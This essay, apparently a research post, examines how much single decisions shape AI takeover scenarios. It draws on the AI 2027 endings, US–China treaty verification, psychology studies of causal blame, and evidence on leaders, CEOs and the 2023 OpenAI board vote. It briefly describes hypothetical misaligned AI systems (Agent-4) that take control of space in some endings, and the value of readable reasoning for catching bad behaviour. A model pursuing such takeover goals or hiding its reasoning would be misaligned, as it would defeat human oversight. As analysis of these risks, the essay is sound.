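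Despite all the changes, the later scenario ends much like the slowdown ending, which surprised its author. All three stories include a treaty between the United States and China that a new AI system called Consensus-1 enforces.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Later scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides about Agent-4 | The committee keeps it running | The committee slows down, and OpenBrain later shuts it down | The President orders a shutdown |
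| Leading American AI has the intended goals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty with Consensus-1 | 2029 | 2028 | Late 2027 |
| Humanity survives | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who gets most of space | Misaligned AI systems | People, under American leadership | Misaligned AI systems |

Humanity survives in the stories where the leading American AI system has the goals its developers intended. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain builds that system after the vote. In the later scenario, Elaris has largely succeeded in giving its system the intended goals before anyone decides what to do about Agent-4. In early 2027, Elaris found that it was harder to catch bad behaviour in systems whose reasoning people couldn't read, so it kept its own system's reasoning readable for several more months, accepting some loss of speed. That business decision may have done more for humanity than the President's order.

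Three related stories can't establish a pattern, though. The later author took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems, and he can't tell whether the similarity reflects something about the world or just a lack of imagination. Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. His story also has an easily missed second branch point, where he thinks the settlement between the AI systems could plausibly have collapsed into a world war. He had it hold largely because that version was easier to work out.

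### The agreement missing from *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China fail to agree on a pause in 2027 however the committee votes. Chinese diplomats raise the idea without success in August, before the story splits into its two endings. In the race ending, the President turns down China's offer in November. In the slowdown ending, China wants a mutual slowdown in December, but neither government wants to look weak or trusts the available technology to catch the other cheating, so they do nothing.

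Kokotajlo's team has since built a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, around that agreement. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is openly a recommendation. As Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026, Plan A proposes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Other major powers would join the slowdown.

In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo discussed an American president who faces this choice in 2028 or 2029. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. A president could still have considerable leverage, even though adoption is unlikely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without a deal and 15% with one, and that a serious attempt to get a deal would succeed half the time. By trying, she would reduce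 the risk from 60% to 37.5%. If the Chinese leader would refuse any terms, trying would not reduce it at all.

Much of her leverage would therefore depend on other people's work. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, inspectors could verify a deal because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre, but engineers still have to develop it and show that it works. In the later scenario, the emergency treaty holds only because people had invested in such tools beforehand. If an engineer makes verification work a year sooner, a president might be able to accept an offer she would otherwise have to reject.

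Plan A is also meant to protect the deal against later leaders. The world would keep building data centres during a decade of slow progress, so if the deal collapsed, a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. A president who slowed AI down for ten years might then only have made the eventual race faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants the two sides to arrange for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return both sides roughly to where they started.

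He also now doubts an assumption behind the committee's choice. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its whole lead within about two months of slowing down. If DeepCent would have slowed down too, the members who voted to continue were overestimating how much of that lead OpenBrain would lose by being cautious.

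### What strategy games add

A written scenario follows one path from each choice, but different people can play through a similar crisis many times in a strategy game. Kokotajlo's team runs such games, called tabletop exercises, in which participants play the people who would have to make the decisions. *AI 2027* became more specific about how events might unfold because of these exercises. Kokotajlo found the later scenario's rapid upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in the exercises. He gives no figures and doesn't describe what players did differently in the games that ended another way.

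In a longer series of games called Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what the facilitators learned from 43 games. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game's course.

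These accounts suggest that neither disaster nor a treaty is inevitable in the games. But a game can make agreement look too easy, because a player who gives up her country's lead faces no real losses and no generals or voters who might punish her. Facilitators also decide what happens when someone tries something unusual, so the results depend partly on the facilitators' beliefs about AI.

We also can't tell which choice caused the differences between games, since many players choose differently each time. To measure the effect of the committee's vote, facilitators could start every game just after it, with half the groups starting from a vote to continue and half from a vote to slow down. If the true chances of a good outcome were 0.04 and 0.16, they would need nearly 100 games from each starting point for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The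 two sets together would be more than four times as many games as the Intelligence Rising facilitators reported after four years.

### Checks for a branch point

Readers can examine any branching scenario for themselves, including ones that don't involve a vote. These checks need only the text and a pencil:

- **Write down the outcome and a date** before comparing the endings. "Humanity survives until 2031" and "citizens still govern themselves" can give different answers.
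- **List every other difference between the endings.** For each one, ask whether the decision caused it, made it possible, or had nothing to do with it.
- **Move the helpful events to the other ending.** If outside experts could have arrived after either choice, don't credit the decision with everything they found.
- **Find out how the authors wrote each ending.** If they were aiming for a particular result, estimate separately how often the choice would lead there.
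- **Look for the last moment when someone could still have changed course,** and for anything earlier that had already made the decision useless.
- **Trace how the question reached the people who decided it.** Someone who found the evidence, leaked it or added an option may have had more leverage than any of them.

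## Why do people credit the last visible decision?

In a branching scenario, a few people in a room usually make the biggest choice just before the story divides. When psychologists ask what caused an outcome, people tend to favour recent, sudden and unusual events like this one. The experiments involved coin tosses, sports teams and shipbuilders, not AI takeovers, so applying their results to scenarios means extrapolating.

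### The last of several equal contributions

In 1990 Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram asked people to imagine two men, Jones and Cooper, who would each win a prize if their coins came up the same. Jones tossed first and Cooper second, and the coins didn't match. Neither man could control his coin, yet 92% of participants expected Jones to blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones.

In another of their experiments, participants played a teacher choosing questions for a student's test. They chose easier questions if the student had already finished studying, presumably because they feared a bad result would look like the teacher's fault. People seem to expect whoever moves last to be blamed, even when they move last themselves.

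The coin-toss result has been replicated. Killingberg (2023), a bachelor's thesis from Norway, repeated the experiment with 211 people, and a related experiment that included four-player games with 664. In both, people found it easiest to imagine a more recent event going differently. *Revisiting Temporality Effect* (Nordbø, 2023) also replicated the coin-toss result, including the findings on blame and guilt. But the effect disappeared or reversed in an exploratory follow-up that suggested a role for choice. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to scenarios, which are about choices.

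Barbara Spellman proposed in *Crediting Causality* (1997) that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Before Jones and Cooper toss their coins, the chance of a match is 50%. It is still 50% after Jones gets heads and falls to 0 after Cooper gets tails, so Cooper's toss accounts for the whole change. When each event causes the next, the first may change the probability most, and people then give it most of the credit. Spellman found both patterns in four experiments with college students.

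Her account has trouble with a case in *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012). A man swallows a deadly poison but dies in a car crash before it takes effect. People name the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made his death almost certain.

Another explanation is that people find it easier to imagine recent events going differently. *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, by Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, tests this on data from other researchers' experiments. In the story, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad switches on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package gets through. People gave Clara more credit than Anna when Clara acted last, but gave Anna more in the other orders.

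The best-fitting model assumed that when people imagined alternatives, they nearly always left the first event as it was (a probability of 0.92), usually left the second (0.71) and seldom left the third (0.17). Its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the average judgments, compared with 0.64 for a version in which people did not favour changing recent events. The three probabilities were fitted to people's judgments about causes, so they are indirect evidence of what people imagined.

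Henne and other colleagues had earlier run five experiments with 5,507 people. Participants favoured the last event as the cause when every event was necessary, and the first when either would have been enough alone. Asking them to imagine the earlier event going differently weakened this pattern. Readers of a scenario could do the same by imagining a different choice a year before the vote.

### When the result is already settled

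People don't always give the most credit to whoever acts last. Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked 41 people to judge teams of three athletes in an invented Olympic sport. The athletes performed one after another, each scoring from 0 to 10 points, and the team qualified if its total reached 15. Participants then rated each athlete's credit or blame from 0 to 10.

When all three athletes had the same score and the first two had already made failure certain, the third got about two points less blame than the others. If the result was still undecided before her turn, she got about as much blame as they did. Likewise, when the team had already qualified before her turn, she got almost three points less credit than her teammates.

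In a second experiment, 78 people saw the same scores but were told that the athletes had not known how their teammates did. When the scores were equal, participants no longer held the third athlete less responsible. They seem to have excused a weak performance only if the athlete knew that it no longer mattered.

A scoreboard shows when a game's result is settled, but readers of a scenario may have no such signal. For example, a rival may have copied an AI system before a committee votes on shutting it down, without the members or the readers knowing. Those readers will probably judge the vote as if the outcome still depended on it.

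### Unusual and sudden events

When a driver runs a red light and collides with another car, people call that driver the cause, although the crash also required the other car to be there. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe (2017) studied how far this preference for abnormal causes extends. In one of their cases, two colleagues enter a room and set off a motion detector, and in some versions one of them is not supposed to be there. If the detector needed two people, participants rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause than someone who had permission. If one person was enough, they rated the rule-breaker as less of a cause.

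One explanation is that people tend to imagine what would normally have happened in place of a strange event. Without the rule-breaker, a detector that needs two people to set it off would stay silent, but one that needs a single person would still go off.

An emergency vote is unusual, while buying more chips and letting an AI system do a little more of the research each week soon become routine. If people prefer abnormal causes, they would therefore focus on the vote and overlook the routine decisions that made it necessary. But they could also credit a whistleblower over the committee, since leaking a memo breaks more rules than voting does.

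Suddenness has a less consistent effect. Cheung, Leone and colleagues, in *Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning about Gradual and Abrupt Events* (2025), gave 109 people short stories in which a gradual cause and an abrupt cause both contributed to the outcome. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the abrupt cause of environmental damage at 5.45 and the gradual cause at 4.53. They also favoured abrupt causes in stories about money. But in stories about improving physical health, they rated the gradual cause at 6.00 and the abrupt one at 4.21, perhaps because people expect fitness to come from months of exercise.

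A second study, with 164 people, changed the order of events in the stories about money. Participants now tended to give higher ratings to whichever cause came later, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own. When asked how the outcome could have been avoided, they still mentioned the abrupt event more often in both orders. This may be because it is easier to imagine undoing one large event than many small ones. In a takeover scenario, for example, a reader can imagine undoing a vote much more quickly than undoing three years of growing dependence on AI.

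People also tend to see actions as more causal than failures to act. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) reports that this tendency reverses in cases of overdetermination, where more than one cause would have been enough on its own. If the usual pattern holds when people read scenarios, they will notice the official who signs an order and overlook the one who never asked for a safety test.

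### Who seemed important beforehand

Suppose a swimmer drowns in front of twenty people, any of whom could have saved him. Each of them was pivotal, but each probably feels less responsible than a lone witness would. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) explain such judgments by *pivotality* and *criticality*. Pivotality is how close a person came to changing the outcome, and they measure it much as Chockler and Halpern measure degree of responsibility. Criticality is how important a person seems for the outcome before anyone acts, so a lone witness is more critical than one of twenty. They found support for their model in earlier studies and in a new experiment that varied both quantities.

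The way a team's tasks fit together also affects blame. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people blamed a player more for failing when a teammate with a complementary task succeeded than when a teammate with a substitutable task did. When tasks are complementary, both players have to succeed, so one player's failure wastes the other's success.

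Scenario writers influence how critical their characters seem. If a writer introduces a committee as the body that will decide and describes its members' doubts on the way to the meeting, those members seem essential before anyone has voted. An engineer who appears in half a sentence will seem less critical, even if the committee could not have acted without her work.

### When people can see the substitutes

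The preferences described so far could lead people to overlook replaceability. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested whether people consider it when they can see who else was available. They described a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw pictures, each showing three craftspeople who had built a ship and how many others in the village had the same skills. Participants then rated each builder's responsibility from 0 to 100.

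The *counterfactual replacement model* predicts these ratings by simulating what would have happened if, say, the carpenter had said no. The village would have asked the other carpenters one by one until somebody agreed. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the *i*th substitute would have said yes, the probability of finding a replacement is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

and the higher this is, the less responsible the carpenter should seem. With three substitutes who would each have said yes with probability 0.75, it is 98%.

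Wu and Gerstenberg ran three experiments with 100 people each. Half of each group judged craftspeople and the other half judged gears in a machine. The first experiment varied the number of substitutes, and the second also varied how busy the craftspeople were or how brittle the gears were. In the third, participants also learned how available the actual contributor had been. The correlations between the model's predictions and the average ratings ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. (The researchers chose the probabilities that fitted the ratings best, which flatters the model somewhat.)

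The effects were fairly small. In the second experiment, participants gave a craftsperson an average responsibility rating of 69.5 if she had four busy substitutes, and 63.3 if she had four who were mostly free. In the best-fitting model, a busy substitute says yes with probability 0.25 and a free one with probability 0.75. The first craftsperson's leverage over whether the ship got built, meaning the chance that all four substitutes would say no, was therefore about 0.32 (0.75⁴), while the second's was about 0.004 (0.25⁴). The second craftsperson had about 80 times less leverage, but her rating was only about six points lower.

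This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can be responsible for an outcome without having leverage over it. Some participants ignored substitutes altogether. In the first experiment, a model that gave everyone equal responsibility best fit the judgments of 18 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople.

The experiments included only successful ships and machines. Wu and Gerstenberg expect similar results for bad outcomes, and point to a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which people could earn money by letting a mouse die. More were willing to do so as traders in a market, where they could tell themselves that someone else would make the trade if they didn't.

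People therefore seem able to take replaceability into account, at least when the substitutes are shown. A scenario about a chief executive who approves a dangerous system could also include the two people most likely to succeed her and what each would have done.

Readers may also apply different standards to people and machines. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg's *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which 50 people watched 16 car journeys where a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The journeys came in pairs in which the car took the same route but traffic elsewhere differed. That difference changed whether they would have arrived on time if the human had made the other choice about who should drive.

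That difference affected how responsible participants held the human. Their judgments of the AI depended on how much it had contributed to the delay. If readers treat takeover scenarios the same way, they will ask what the committee could have done differently and seldom ask how the AI would have responded.

### Leaders and hindsight

James Meindl and his colleagues used the term *the romance of leadership* for people's habit of explaining an organisation's results by its leaders. In a 1985 paper, Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich combined counts of newspaper articles and other publications about leadership with experiments in which students read short accounts of a company's results. The students were most inclined to credit or blame the leader when performance had risen or fallen sharply. Meindl and Ehrlich later found that people rated the same results more highly when told that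 leadership had produced them.

An AI takeover would be about as extreme as outcomes get. If the pattern extends that far, readers will be strongly tempted to explain a takeover by what a president or chief executive decided. Writers may be tempted too, and a scene about a president is also easier to write than one about a supply chain.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were not told how it ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told the British had won put it at about 57%.

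A story with one ending can make every choice in it look futile, because the ending seems bound to happen. A story with two endings may instead make the choice that separates them look more decisive than it is. Suppose a reader would have given humanity a 40% chance of surviving after a cautious vote and 30% after a reckless one, which makes the vote's leverage 0.1. She then reads one ending in which people survive after the cautious vote and another in which they die after the reckless one. If each ending moves her estimate by 20 percentage points, slightly less than in Fischhoff's experiment, she will now say 60% and 10%. The vote's leverage will seem to be 0.5, although she has learned only how the writers imagined the two outcomes.

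### When the last person deserves the credit

Sometimes the last person to decide does have the most leverage. Suppose three managers must approve a product in turn, and each is equally likely to say yes or no. The first manager's approval gives the product a 25% chance of launching and her refusal gives it none, so her leverage is 0.25. If she approves, the second manager's leverage is 0.5. If he approves too, the third manager's is 1. Someone who gives the third manager most of the credit for the launch is right that the third decision changed the odds most, though a refusal by any of the three would have stopped it.

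The same is true when everyone can still undo the earlier steps. In England, a buyer can view a house, make an offer and pay for a survey, and still withdraw without penalty until the two sides exchange contracts. Signing the contract is the choice that settles the sale, so it would be odd to credit the first viewing.

Suppose a farmer has borrowed against his land for ten years and can't repay the loans. He signs the farm over to the bank, which would seize it that month if he refused. Signing is the last and most visible decision, but it makes almost no difference to whether he keeps the farm. Anyone who wanted to save it should have talked to him before he borrowed.

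## What happens when leaders are lost by chance?

A company's profits may double under one chief executive and halve under the next even if the first was no better at the job. The second may have taken over just as demand collapsed, or the board may have hired him because it saw trouble coming. Comparisons between national leaders have the same problem. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. Growth therefore affects who is in power, so a correlation between changes of leader and changes in growth doesn't show that leaders affect growth.

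Researchers can't remove leaders at random to measure their effect on economic growth, but some leaders die of heart attacks or in plane crashes, at times that usually have nothing to do with the economy. Economists call these deaths natural experiments. If, across many of them, growth changes more than usual afterward, the change of leader is the likely reason.

Most of these studies test what Greenstein called actor dispensability, since they compare a leader with whoever came next. A leader's decisions could have mattered even if a study finds no effect, because the successor may have made the same ones.

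### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because assassins may act in response to events in the country. They had enough data to study 57 of the deaths from illness or accident, and compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

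In some countries, growth changed sharply after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. But growth rises and falls in every country, so anyone looking for striking cases will find some. Jones and Olken had to show that growth changed more around these deaths than at other times.

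They couldn't do this by averaging the changes, because a successor is about as likely to be worse as better. The average was in fact almost exactly zero. They looked at the size of the changes instead, using a model in which a country's growth in any year is

usual growth + *θ* × (the leader's quality) + random noise

Leader quality has a standard deviation of 1, so *θ* is how much annual growth increases when a leader is one standard deviation better. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, then noise alone gives the difference between two averages of *T* years a variance of 2*σ*²/*T*. Jones and Olken divided each squared change by this variance and took the average, *J*. It should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and it was 1.312. Rearranging the model gives

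*θ* = *σ* × √[(*J* − 1) / (*T*(1 − *ρ*))]

where *ρ* is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. With *σ* at 6 percentage points, *T* at 5 and *ρ* at 0, *θ* is about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes, which suggests that the deaths explain the result.

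The formula also shows that the test can miss an effect when successors closely resemble their predecessors, because growth will then hardly change after a leader's death, even if it depends heavily on the leader. With a *ρ* of 0.75, the same *J* would imply a *θ* of 3 percentage points.

The effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 percentage points, and strongest where they ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. Parliaments and courts may prevent democratic leaders from doing much good or harm, or elections may produce fairly similar leaders. The sample also included only 22 democratic leaders, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

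*Leader Value Added*, by William Easterly and Steven Pennings, disputes that leaders matter more in non-democracies. They estimated each leader's contribution to growth and found that few leaders made a statistically significant one. Leaders in non-democracies were no more likely to do so than leaders in democracies. They also concluded that average growth during a leader's time in office, the obvious measure, is "largely useless". So we can have good evidence that leaders matter without being able to say which ones were good.

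### Assassination attempts that failed

The success of an assassination attempt often depends on luck, even though assassins don't choose their moments at random. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he had to leave early to catch a train.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), a draft of a paper published in 2009, uses the luck involved in assassination attempts to compare countries whose leader died with countries whose leader survived. Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of these, someone fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died. The year before the attempts, the two groups of countries were similar in seven of the eight respects that Jones and Olken checked, including democracy, war and the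 leader's age, but they differed in population.

An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy if the leader died than if he survived. Ten years later, the difference was 19 points. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to happen lawfully. In democracies, the leader's death made no difference to either measure.

The results for war are less certain. If a small conflict was already under way, the leader's death made it more likely to intensify. There is weaker evidence that a death shortened major wars, and none that it affected whether new ones began.

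All these figures compare successful assassination attempts with failed ones, so they don't show how an attempt compares with no attempt. About three-quarters of attempts fail, and some evidence suggests that a failure makes democracy slightly less likely, perhaps because the survivor cracks down on opponents. Jones and Olken conclude that attempts make a country's path less predictable but on average shift it at most modestly towards democracy or war.

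### Chief executives in hospital

The best natural experiments on chief executives come from Denmark, where researchers can match company accounts with personal records. In an early draft of *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) found that firms did worse after the death of their chief executive or a member of the chief executive's close family. The death of a board member had no similar effect.

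In the final version, Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) studied hospital stays at 12,753 firms between 1996 and 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the firm's operating profitability fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. Patients stay off work long after they leave hospital, which helps explain the size of the effect. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital in a year missed 39 days of work, compared with seven for those with no hospital stay. The effect of other senior managers' hospital stays was about half as large.

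A failing business can make its boss ill, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors don't link to stress. Chief executives might also put off treatment until business is slow, so the researchers repeated it for the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The results were similar both times.

While a chief executive is in hospital, however, the job goes partly undone for a few weeks rather than passing to a new chief executive. The study is good evidence that somebody has to run the firm, but it doesn't show whether a different person would have run it equally well.

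Share prices allow a more direct comparison, because when a chief executive dies, investors have to judge the firm's prospects under a successor. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024) found that share price reactions to these deaths predict later changes in operating performance, so investors seem to know something about which chief executives were doing well. They conclude that chief executives matter, but that many reduce the value of their firms. For example, a firm's value tends to rise when an old chief executive dies.

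### How much of the "CEO effect" is luck?

Most research on chief executives uses the records of many firms rather than deaths or illnesses. It removes the influence of the year, the industry and the firm itself, then calculates how much of the remaining variation in profits coincides with changes of chief executive. This amount, known as the CEO effect, is often around 15% of the total variation.

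Luck alone can produce a figure like that. Suppose profits are completely random and each chief executive serves five years. Some will have better five-year averages than others, and those differences will account for about a fifth of the variation in yearly profits.

In 2014, Markus Fitza tested how much of chief executives' apparent effect on profits could be due to chance. He replaced the profits in a database of American firms with random numbers, and the chief executives still appeared to explain 13.3% of the variation, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. He concluded that only about 4–5% of the variation could clearly be distinguished from chance.

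Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, objected that Fitza had left out a standard correction. Adding variables to a statistical model always makes it appear to explain at least as much, and adjusted R-squared allows for this. They also tried multilevel modelling, which takes account of the way chief executives belong to firms and firms to industries. Both methods gave a CEO effect of practically zero for random numbers and a substantial one for real profits:

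| Method | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin's, with adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin's, with multilevel modelling | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. His original random numbers were independent, but good luck in business often lasts. A chief executive who arrives just before a five-year boom will look talented for five years, and a correction that treats each year's luck as independent won't remove that.

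In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) devised a test that allows for lasting luck. Suppose Ann ran a firm for eight years, then Bob for three and Carol for five. The test shuffles their order, so that Carol might get the first five years, Ann the next eight and Bob the last three. It then measures how much of the variation in the firm's performance these made-up periods appear to explain. After many shuffles, it compares the results with those for the real periods. If leaders matter, performance should change when the real leaders change, so the real periods should explain more of the variation than most of the shuffled ones.

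The results for American mayors show why this is necessary. Differences between mayors appeared to explain 60.8% of the variation in local employment, but the shuffled mayors appeared to explain 60.6%.

The test found evidence that national leaders affect economic growth. Their real periods in office explained 27.5% of the variation in growth, compared with an average of 24.4% for the shuffled periods. Only three of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real data. Berry and Fowler estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, nearly the same as Jones and Olken found by studying leaders' deaths. Like Jones and Olken, they found little evidence of an effect in democracies.

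Berry and Fowler found that chief executives had no statistically significant effect on eight of nine outcomes, including cash flow and return on assets, across an average of 395 large American firms a year. The exception was how much cash the firm held. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one such result by luck 37% of the time.

The test can underestimate how much leaders matter. Berry and Fowler assume that leaders affect results only while they are in office, so a chief executive gets no credit for a research programme that succeeds under her successor. They also point out that firms may hire so carefully that their chief executives all perform about equally well. The test would then find no effect, even though replacing one of them with a random person could be a disaster.

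This helps explain why Berry and Fowler find so little effect while the Danish study finds a clear one. A firm may badly need a chief executive even if someone else could do the job about as well as the current one. The dispute over the exact percentage is harder to settle, partly because the answer depends heavily on the method. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The CEO in context technique revisited*, note that another technique produces a much larger CEO effect than either of those in the table.

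Even where leaders clearly matter, it takes a long time to identify a good one. Berry and Fowler found strong effects for sports coaches, but no American professional football coach had ever had a record clearly better than luck until he had coached for five seasons.

### When a star scientist dies

The studies of company heads measure the effect on the firm, not on the rest of its industry. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined how a leading scientist's death affects others in the field. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with those of similar scientists who lived.

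After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader who was still alive.

A study of only the stars' own research groups would have found a serious loss. Across the field, other people replaced much of the lost work, but they took it in new directions. As with the executive's new product, the person affected the kind of work that appeared more than the amount.

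These are averages over many fields, and newcomers had years to enter them. The averages don't show how quickly anyone could replace a scientist whose work was urgent.

### Filtered and unfiltered leaders

In *Indispensable* (2012), the political scientist Gautam Mukunda proposed an explanation of when a leader's identity matters. He measures a leader's impact against what the most likely alternative leader would have done. Organisations that watch candidates for years, promoting some and rejecting others, end up choosing from a group of similar people. Mukunda calls the leaders they choose *filtered*. If a filtered leader had lost the final contest, the rival who won would probably have led in much the same way. *Unfiltered* leaders reach the top without that scrutiny, so they are more likely to do something their rivals would not have done.

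Abraham Lincoln is one of his examples. Lincoln had served a single term in Congress when he won the Republican nomination in 1860. The favourite, William Seward, had been governor of New York and had served in the Senate for more than a decade. In 1861 Seward wanted to give up Fort Sumter, a federal fort in South Carolina, but Lincoln sent it supplies. The Confederates attacked the fort and the Civil War began.

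Long selection keeps out the worst candidates but also some brilliant ones. The theory therefore predicts that unfiltered leaders will include both the best and the worst, not that they will be better overall. Mukunda found this pattern in historians' rankings of American presidents.

That evidence calls for caution because parties may turn to outsiders in a crisis, which gives any president more opportunity to succeed or fail spectacularly. The sample is also small, since there have been only a few dozen presidents. Deciding who counts as unfiltered requires judgment too. Mukunda includes Churchill, who had been in Parliament for most of four decades, because the party's leaders had kept him from the top until the war.

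In terms of Jones and Olken's formula, filtration makes *ρ* high or reduces the variation in quality between leaders. This might explain why they found no effect among autocrats whose countries had political parties. But parties can restrain leaders as well as select them, so restraint could also explain the result.

### What carries over to the heads of AI companies

Several people who run leading AI companies helped to found them, including Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. Satya Nadella, by contrast, rose through the ranks at Microsoft for 22 years before becoming its chief executive. If Mukunda is right, replacing a founder should usually change a company more than replacing someone like Nadella.

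That is only a tendency, because investors and customers also select founders, and those who can't persuade them don't end up running large companies. Founders may also have colleagues who share their views. Amodei started Anthropic with people who had left OpenAI with him, so his most likely successor could share many of his views.

The Danish study gives a second reason to expect large effects. Hospital stays did more damage at fast-growing firms, in industries with highly educated staff, and where power was concentrated, as in family firms and firms without boards. Leading AI companies grow fast and employ many researchers, and in some, one person has unusual control. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. But INSEAD (2020) describes the Danish firms as small and medium-sized businesses. The head of a firm with 30 employees may deal with every important customer,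 which nobody can do at a company with thousands.

The result about profits also doesn't apply to the course of AI as a whole. If a company loses its leader and falls three months behind, its competitors may still release the same kind of system when they would have anyway. The study of star scientists suggests asking separately how much work gets done, who does it and which direction it takes.

We also can't treat every departure as a natural experiment. OpenAI's board had its own reasons for dismissing Altman in November 2023, so we can't interpret what followed as we would the aftermath of a leader's heart attack.

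The most serious limit of this evidence is that it can miss the importance of rare decisions. Growth and profit reflect thousands of ordinary choices, while the outcome of a takeover scenario may depend on one. Suppose national leaders face a potentially catastrophic choice once in every 500 years of rule. Jones and Olken's comparisons cover ten years around each of 57 deaths, or 570 years in all, so we would expect about one such choice in the whole sample. If the leader chose well, the growth figures would show nothing unusual.

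The same is true of companies. Two chief executives could earn identical profits for ten years and differ only in whether they would shut down a dangerous system if their engineers asked. If the engineers never had to ask, no study of those ten years would find a difference between the two executives.

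## Which individual choices have changed the course of AI so far?

Studies that average over many leaders can miss a single rare decision, so some of those decisions are worth examining one at a time. The best-documented is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. A year earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, while its rival Anthropic had chosen not to release a similar system. Both events depended on earlier choices about what to research and which companies to start.

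Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had paid for. Fortune (2026) reported that a unanimous jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors did not decide whether his allegations were true. We therefore can't use the verdict to judge which witnesses to believe, and several had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

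### Four signatures

On November 16, 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The four were Sutskever, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If any of the four had refused to sign, the board would have split 3–3, so each of them was both a proximate decision-maker in the board's dismissal of Altman that week and pivotal to it.

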